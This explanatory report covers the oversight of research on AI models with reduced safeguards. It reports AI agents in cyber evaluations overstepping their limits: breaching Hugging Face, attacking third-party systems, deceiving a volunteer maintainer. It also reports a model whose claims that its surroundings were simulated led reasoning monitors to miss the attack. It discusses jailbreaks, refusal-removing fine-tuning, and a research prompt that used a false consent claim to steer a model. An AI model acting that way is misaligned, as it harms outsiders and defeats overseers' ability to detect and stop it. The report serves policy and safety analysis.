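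Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but the correction also gives approvers reason to treat an evaluator's first account as provisional. A company that investigates its own test in a week will tend to find the cause that is quickest to identify, and a wrong network setting takes much less time to spot than a fault in a model's reasoning.

### Approval covered the test but not its surroundings

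OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all ran these tests without a live monitor that could stop the agents. Evaluators switch off refusals and classifiers because these safeguards can distort a score, but that reason doesn't apply to live monitoring. A monitor that stops an agent from attacking a stranger's server doesn't affect the measurement of what the agent can do inside the test.

This made the intrusions slow to discover:

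| Case | When agents acted against outsiders | When the evaluator or developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Mainly July 9–13 | July 20, after Hugging Face had already found the intrusion |
| AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 |
| Irregular, with OpenAI models | Not published | OpenAI learned on July 29 |
| Irregular, with Anthropic models | Three cases from April onward, one in January | July 24 for three cases, August for the fourth |

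Monitoring would probably have shortened these delays. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior in its incidents, and that the classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. But both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already understood, and OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the monitors may do worse on unfamiliar incidents.

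Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated led them to the same conclusion. An approver should therefore ask for a monitor that checks where the agent's network traffic goes, as well as one that reads its reasoning.

Approvals also stayed in force too long. AISI applied a decision about internet access, made for weaker models, to stronger ones. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted its evaluation, even though the agents' behavior had changed since the original decision. If approval had expired whenever a stronger model took the test or an agent left its boundary, someone would have had to review the decision in both cases.

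### The instructions left gaps

Anthropic incorrectly told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, and did not specify which systems it could attack. When the models came across real websites, they therefore had a reason to believe the sites were simulated. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write such limits as instructions, for example "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the test environment is set up incorrectly.

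Impossible tasks made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the Hugging Face incident. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. Evaluators can check that a task is solvable before using it, but this is harder when they are testing the upper limit of a model's ability and no one knows whether a solution exists. In that case, they can at least tell the agent that it may give up. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

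Clearer instructions would have helped with some models more than others. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI also saw agents misbehave in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Evaluators should write better prompts, which takes very little effort, but they still need a boundary that holds when the agent ignores the prompt.

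### Outsiders took the risk without agreeing to it

The evaluators decided how much risk to accept, but other people suffered much of the harm. Hugging Face had to contain an attack without knowing who was behind it. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package had no connection to Anthropic's test, and the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had no connection to AISI. None of them could have consented in advance because nobody knew whom the agents would affect.

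After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Other AI executives also pressed for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions. OpenAI published the report on August 26, five weeks after the first announcement. It also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which gave the company more permissive models for its defense, but only after OpenAI's agents had attacked it.

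It is unclear whether anyone is legally responsible. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins said that hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke into a system, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. He also complained that OpenAI had treated the disclosure as publicity, and wrote that if he had committed a computer crime, his statement would have been "written by lawyers, not my marketing team".

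An approver can't get consent from unknown outsiders, but it can require the evaluator to plan for them. The plan could name who will contact anyone the agents reach, set a deadline for that contact, and reserve money for cleanup. Evaluators varied in how quickly they gave notice. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, while Anthropic waited over a weekend after finding that its models had broken into three organizations.

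### What the evaluators changed

OpenAI now requires its monitors to read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during evaluations and training runs in which the model can use tools. The company also wrote clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

The most useful change is a time limit. Responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause such a run unless they could show that the alert was false, at least if the monitor rated the alert as severe enough.

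OpenAI also promised on August 4 to review its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access. It said it would clarify when a test must stop and whom the evaluator must tell. The promise matters most for cases like AISI's and Irregular's, where OpenAI supplied a reduced-safeguard model and someone else ran it. But OpenAI's main later updates, the August account and *Securing our frontier model training environment* from October, deal mainly with the company's own research systems and do not explain how it now judges requests from outsiders.

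Anthropic has been more specific. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions for every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Run the test in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and verify the setup before each evaluation.
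- Under close supervision, have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real test starts.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State the permitted targets and actions in every prompt.
- Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity live, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator determine together whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted scope. These conditions address nearly everything that went wrong in Irregular's environment. They also give Anthropic more influence over the people who examine its models, because it decides whether an evaluator's controls are good enough. For example, an evaluator now needs Anthropic's agreement to test whether a model behaves differently on the open internet.

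After pausing its riskiest cyber tests, AISI spent two months working on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By October 1, it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and changed how it designs them. It now wants staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and it ran its December network test without internet access.

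All three also turned to METR for an independent investigation. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their findings on the Hugging Face incident on the same day as OpenAI's report. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide access for eight weeks, with the option to extend, and lets employees share confidential information with it. But the investigation comes after the harm, and the agreement gives METR no say in whether the next test goes ahead.

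### Shared testing standards

Public standards were slower to appear. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on evaluation in July. AISI announced the guidance on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and before the other cases became public, which was too early for it to draw on most of them. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), the White House finalized a framework in early August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but companies can choose whether to take part.

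In August, Irregular was preparing a paper on how to contain cyber evaluations, and OpenAI promised to bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other companies to work on shared practices. AISI set out its own plans in October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with developers that could later inform formal standards, and says AISI isn't trying to impose requirements on them.

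The closest thing to a common standard came from Australia. On November 12 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers tests in which agents can use tools or networks, or in which the evaluator has reduced or disabled a model's safeguards. Its main advice would have applied directly to the July cases:

- Work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
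- Give the agent few permissions, and use credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke.
- Rehearse an emergency shutdown.
- Use what each incident teaches to improve later tests.

The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits the evidence from Mythos 5. It mainly addresses the senior leaders who authorize such tests. This gives an organization a named person to hold responsible, but that person still works for the organization that wants the results. Under this guidance, OpenAI would still have made its own decision about restarting in July.

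## How far do governments already decide who may use a model without safeguards?

The US government has no general system for approving research on models without safeguards, but in 2026 it began deciding which customers could use particular models. In June it restricted two Anthropic models with an export-control order, then allowed selected organizations to use the one with fewer safeguards again. That month it also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to a small group of customers. Under a framework completed in August, the government invites companies to give officials early access to their most advanced models and to work with officials to choose other early users. It has not published criteria for choosing those users.

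### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, but gave Mythos 5, its reduced-safeguard version, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, so officials were involved before any dispute began.

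Researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined.

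Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the Commerce Department order the company received on June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

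Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The order's wording also covered foreign safety researchers, including the British staff of AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

### How access returned

Mythos 5 came back online first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on the model. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

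Fable 5 took longer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 27 that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) still had to clear it, although other agencies had decided it could safely return. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organizations while Anthropic worked with the government on admitting others, so officials kept some influence over who used the reduced-safeguard model even after the order ended.

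Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first, even though the dispute was about a bypass of the other model's safeguards. This was probably because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5. Officials apparently trusted a list of vetted users more than they trusted safeguards that anyone could try to defeat.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The response to a finding that Anthropic considered minor therefore made the product somewhat less useful to ordinary programmers.

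### The legal tool and its weak points

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. The department doesn't publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually because specific customers might be involved in weapons programs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the Anthropic order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

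The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 statute that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers have questioned several steps in this reasoning:

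- **Whether using a model online is an export.** People who use Fable 5 receive answers, while the model's parameters stay on the servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it.
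- **Whether a model is controlled technology.** A Biden-era rule would have controlled the parameters of advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export regulations a "strained fit" for what Commerce was trying to do.
- **Whether the order could cover everyone.** The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer.

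Mayer Brown found some factual support for the order. The risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use Anthropic's models had a basis in the public record, given what the models could reportedly do in a cyberattack. But the firm questioned the breadth of the remedy and Commerce's authority to impose it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce has since lifted the controls, so the court may have nothing left to decide. If so, the department could use the same legal theory against another company before any judge has examined it.

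### Was the order justified?

The administration's main reason was that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and use the model for attacks. This fear was reasonable in general, because Anthropic itself had warned that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding software flaws, and it had just released a version with safeguards to the public. If Sacks's account is right, officials also tried a voluntary fix before issuing an order.

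Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it revealed were minor and already known. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases, since no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same material, and several found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could produce that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a security specialist at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and likewise found no risks that other public models didn't present.

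The published evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how serious Amazon's finding was, though the government has not published a technical case. But officials had other reasons to worry about Fable 5. On the day of its release, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. Within hours the team had obtained harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row.

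Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who thought the administration was using regulation to hurt a company it disliked. Two weeks later, officials also restricted OpenAI, with which they had better relations. This counts somewhat against the theory, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

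Amodei accepts that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that Amodei had called for such a power that same month, provided it rested on outside assessment and protected against political favoritism. Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless export letter". The Commerce Department could have met part of Amodei's condition with its own staff. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of AISI, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had also compared Amazon's finding with what weaker models could do, Lutnick would have had much better information when he signed the order.

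### What the case means for people who find a bypass

Responsible disclosure would normally have required Amazon to tell Anthropic about the bypass before Jassy called Bessent, but public accounts of the June case don't establish whether it did. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had told it of a jailbreak of this kind that led to a harmful result. Amazon may still have reported the bypass by then, because Anthropic regarded Amazon's result as harmless.

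AISI's finding was arguably more serious than Amazon's, since it was a step toward a universal jailbreak. Anthropic mentioned the finding in its launch announcement, and as far as the public record shows, the government did not base its order on it. The two cases suggest that the consequences of a finding may depend more on who reports it, and to whom, than on how severe it is.

There was no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity at the time. Because of the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Amazon's finding would probably score low on that scale for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work. But Anthropic led the drafting and its own product had just been shut down, so its score would not have reassured officials. They would have trusted a score from CAISI more.

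The episode could lead to more reporting or less, and nobody has published figures from before and after it. Anthropic has made reporting easier by opening its HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks, and it said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one to Anthropic should now expect officials to hear of it.

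That could deter some people from reporting flaws. A doctoral student from India who finds a small flaw might reasonably worry that reporting it would cut off her own access, along with everyone else's. An AI company also has a new reason to keep quiet about partial bypasses, while a rival that finds one has a new incentive to take it directly to federal officials. Finders could avoid much of this by reporting to the company and CAISI at the same time, provided officials waited for a severity score before restricting access, except in an emergency.

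### The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day Mythos 5 returned, but only about 20 customers could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, reports that the Trump administration had asked for the limit and that the customers needed its approval. OpenAI's own announcement was softer, saying that the company had told the government which partners were participating. If the government was only informed, it may have no right to remove a customer from the list, as it would if its approval were required.

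This limit went further than control over reduced-safeguard models because it applied to OpenAI's new flagship with its safeguards on. OpenAI said the model was better at helping people fix flaws than at carrying out attacks. The company accepted the limit as a temporary step but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It released the model more widely in July.

Because OpenAI agreed, the government did not have to show that it had the legal power to impose the limit. OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just seen what happened after Amodei reportedly turned down a request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the two cases as proof that the government had created an involuntary preapproval system and labeled it voluntary. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate advanced AI, objected that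 appointees were deciding company by company who got access, without any law, process or oversight.

### The voluntary testing framework

A week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and helps defend government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

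The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do the following:

- Ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- Work with the government to choose those partners.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. It briefed selected companies on August 4 but decided not to publish the text. An official defended the decision to Axios, saying that unclassified information does not have to be broadcast to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

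Most of what is known comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models, though officials told companies they were considering a change, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

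On paper, the framework lets officials decide whether a model is covered and help choose its early users. It doesn't let them forbid a release, and it contains no known procedure for approving a particular experiment. The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, but this limit applies only to that section. Ten days after the order, Commerce imposed a license requirement on Anthropic under export law. Critics such as the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), therefore call the framework voluntary in name only.

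How trusted partners are chosen matters most to someone who wants a reduced-safeguard model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the government has published no criteria for them, so a hospital or university can't tell whether it would qualify. The paper also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments and that the government's standards agency publish criteria for partners. Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that missed the briefings may not volunteer for a process they know little about.

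*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials asked companies for versions as close to release as possible. A release-ready version normally has its safeguards on, so the government would also need one with them off to measure the model's full cyber ability. The limit on employees' access could also hinder a company's own safety tests. If it extended to outside evaluators, they could lose their best chance to find problems before release, such as the missing refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

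### How government institutes get reduced-safeguard models

AISI and CAISI get models by agreement with the developers. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government's page announcing them disappeared within a week, and Reuters got no immediate answer when it asked why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

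A developer can give AISI a version of its model with some safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did for AISI's Zero Energy test, or let AISI disable them, as in the tests that went wrong in July. Anthropic's June commitments to the US government cover both the model and its safeguards. It also promised computing power for the government testers' research and technical staff to work beside them. But its promise of early access applies only to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security.

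CAISI has no permanent legal authority from Congress, as JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* points out, so it depends on companies' consent. If a company declines, CAISI can still test the public product like any other customer, but it can't measure what the model could do without its safeguards. The company may also have to deal with other parts of the government, which have stronger tools:

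| Arrangement | What officials can decide | If the company declines |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Whether foreign nationals may use the model, and which organizations are exempt | It risks penalties under export law |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol | Which customers get the model first | No stated penalty, but Anthropic's case was a recent warning |
| August framework | Whether a model is covered and, with the developer, who gets it early | No penalty in the executive order |
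| Testing agreements with AISI and CAISI | How to test the model and what to report | The institute tests only what the public can use |

AISI depends on companies' goodwill, but its record suggests that this doesn't stop it from publishing findings that might embarrass them. It announced its progress against Fable 5's safeguards on the day Anthropic released the model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since let it test models with reduced safeguards. The US government may be a larger threat to AISI's access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, and an order worded like the one in June would bar AISI's British staff from a model even if its developer wanted them to test it.

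## Who reviews safeguard research at universities and on models anyone can download?

Usually nobody has to approve this research before it begins. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing requests without asking the developer, and a university ethics board normally reviews a project only if it involves human participants. Most reviews happen either before the developer releases the model or when the researcher wants to publish.

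### Why the developer can't act as gatekeeper

Several studies have shown that a small amount of further training can cheaply remove a model's refusals. The developer's other safeguards don't come with the download, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) shifts much of the work of reducing risk to the model's early training and to people outside the company.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own needs. A hospital that retrains a model on its patient notes, for example, might not notice that the model now refuses fewer requests. A rule that required approval only for deliberately removing safeguards would miss this case.

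The lack of a gatekeeper also has a benefit, because critics can test a model against its developer's wishes. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, so SaferAI could measure only the open model's cyber abilities.

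*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting downloads addresses the wrong problem, because closed models have the same weakness when companies let customers retrain them. Retraining can indeed remove refusals from both kinds of model, but a company that retrains a model on its own servers can still watch what customers do and cut them off.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The best time to review an open-weight model is before its release, while the developer can still withhold it. OpenAI did an unusually thorough review before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about an altered copy. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead asked how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if a skilled attacker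 retrained it.

OpenAI played the role of an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It trained the model until the model almost never refused, then trained one version to do better at biology and another at cybersecurity.

OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3, which it had already judged to be below "High" risk in both subjects. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

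On long-form questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. In separate tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1.

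Retraining made little difference to the model's performance on cybersecurity tests. The ordinary model hadn't refused these tests, so removing its refusals uncovered no additional ability. Without hints, no version completed any of the five simulated network attacks.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from open models already available. It didn't retrain those models, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated the danger gpt-oss would add. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training dataset was small and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

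They also warned against judging each model only against the last one, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps that each pass review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. A reviewer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with rival models.

### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't do

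OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training, and could question its authors for an hour. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. As a result, OpenAI added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and replaced an outdated virology test.

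METR (2025) said it could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and that it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It asked for clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them, so METR couldn't check how close the model had come to them.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR said its conclusions didn't change.

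The reviewers improved the experiment but had no vote on the release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached "High". The company went ahead with the release in August 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* notes that developers make such decisions alone, without shared standards.

OpenAI published the general approach and the scores but withheld the altered models and the details an attacker would need to copy the training. This was a sensible compromise because it lets other researchers criticize the reasoning, although they can't repeat the experiment exactly.

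### Similar tests in 2026

The closest recent counterpart comes from Thinking Machines, a US company that released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes training versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on weapons-related and cyber tasks. The altered versions performed comparably to existing open models, so the company concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk.

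Four outside organizations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI covered weapons and cyber abilities, Apollo Research looked for behavior such as scheming and sabotage, and Scale AI and Handshake AI tested general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users. None found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models.

Thinking Machines' study is harder to judge than OpenAI's. The company's account gives no scores for the altered models. It describes removing refusals but not the extra training in dangerous subjects that OpenAI did, so Thinking Machines may have tested against a weaker attacker. The company says it will publish a more detailed framework, including the conditions under which it would stop a release.

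Government institutes can sometimes test a model before its parameters become public. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the parameters by July 27. AISI and CAISI tested the model's cyber abilities between those dates, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Such a test can give defenders advance warning of a model's abilities, but neither institute could order a Chinese company to delay the release.

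The need for these reviews has grown since gpt-oss failed at every simulated network attack. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Z.ai's newer model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also judged the model highly capable in a separate assessment after its release.

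Reviewers also lack an agreed test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst an altered model might do. It also suggests that leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may be a safeguard that still works after a model is downloaded. In one study, filtering out text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as standard methods did. OpenAI tried a milder measure, roughly halving the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, and saw no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

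### What a university ethics board covers

At US universities, the ethics board, called an institutional review board, protects people who take part in research. It checks, for example, that participants understand the risks and can refuse, and that researchers keep participants' data private. Federal rules require this review for most federally funded research on people, and many universities apply it more widely.

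A study of a model alone has no participants, so it usually falls outside the board's remit, however dangerous the model's answers might be. The table shows how this would normally apply to five kinds of project.

| Project | Does an ethics board review it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining an open-weight model and scoring its answers to questions about pathogens | Usually not |
| Running an agent against a simulated network | Usually not |
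| Comparing how well novices do a laboratory task with and without a model's help | Yes, because the novices are participants |
| Studying private chat logs that identify the users | Usually yes |
| Having a model argue with strangers online to see whether they change their minds | Yes |

Novice trials are a common way to test whether a model's knowledge would help someone in practice. Suppose a university gives half of its volunteers a reduced-safeguard model and the other half an ordinary search engine. The university's review board would ask whether the laboratory is safe and what the volunteers have agreed to, but would focus less on whether they might later misuse what they learned. Under US rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks they weigh.

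Some boards bring in people who could spot other problems. According to Report on Research Compliance (2024), Cornell University's chief information security officer and a legal office contact attend board meetings. Vanessa McCaffery, who administers the board, said its task was to protect participants but that it also didn't want to approve anything that could cause legal trouble for them or the university. A security officer might well ask where a student plans to run an altered model, but only if the project reaches the board.

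The board also has to rely on the research plan. In AISI's July evaluation, an agent deceived a volunteer software maintainer, but the plan for a similar university test would have looked like a project without human participants.

### The University of Zurich experiment

Even a project that clearly involves people can go wrong after an ethics review. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite challenges to their opinions, to test how persuasive a model could be. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots posted more than a thousand comments. Some posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

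The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study was "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its advice was not legally binding, a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and the researchers themselves were responsible for carrying out the project. By contrast, an ethics board working under US federal rules can refuse to approve a study or suspend it.

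The researchers also used a separate AI model to guess personal details such as users' age, ethnicity and political views from their past posts, so that the bots could tailor their arguments. The published prompt falsely told this model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". It added that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users didn't know about the study. It is unclear whether the false claim bypassed a safeguard, because the model might have complied without it. An ethics committee that asked to see the prompts beforehand could have caught the false claim.

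The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that disclosing their use of AI would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

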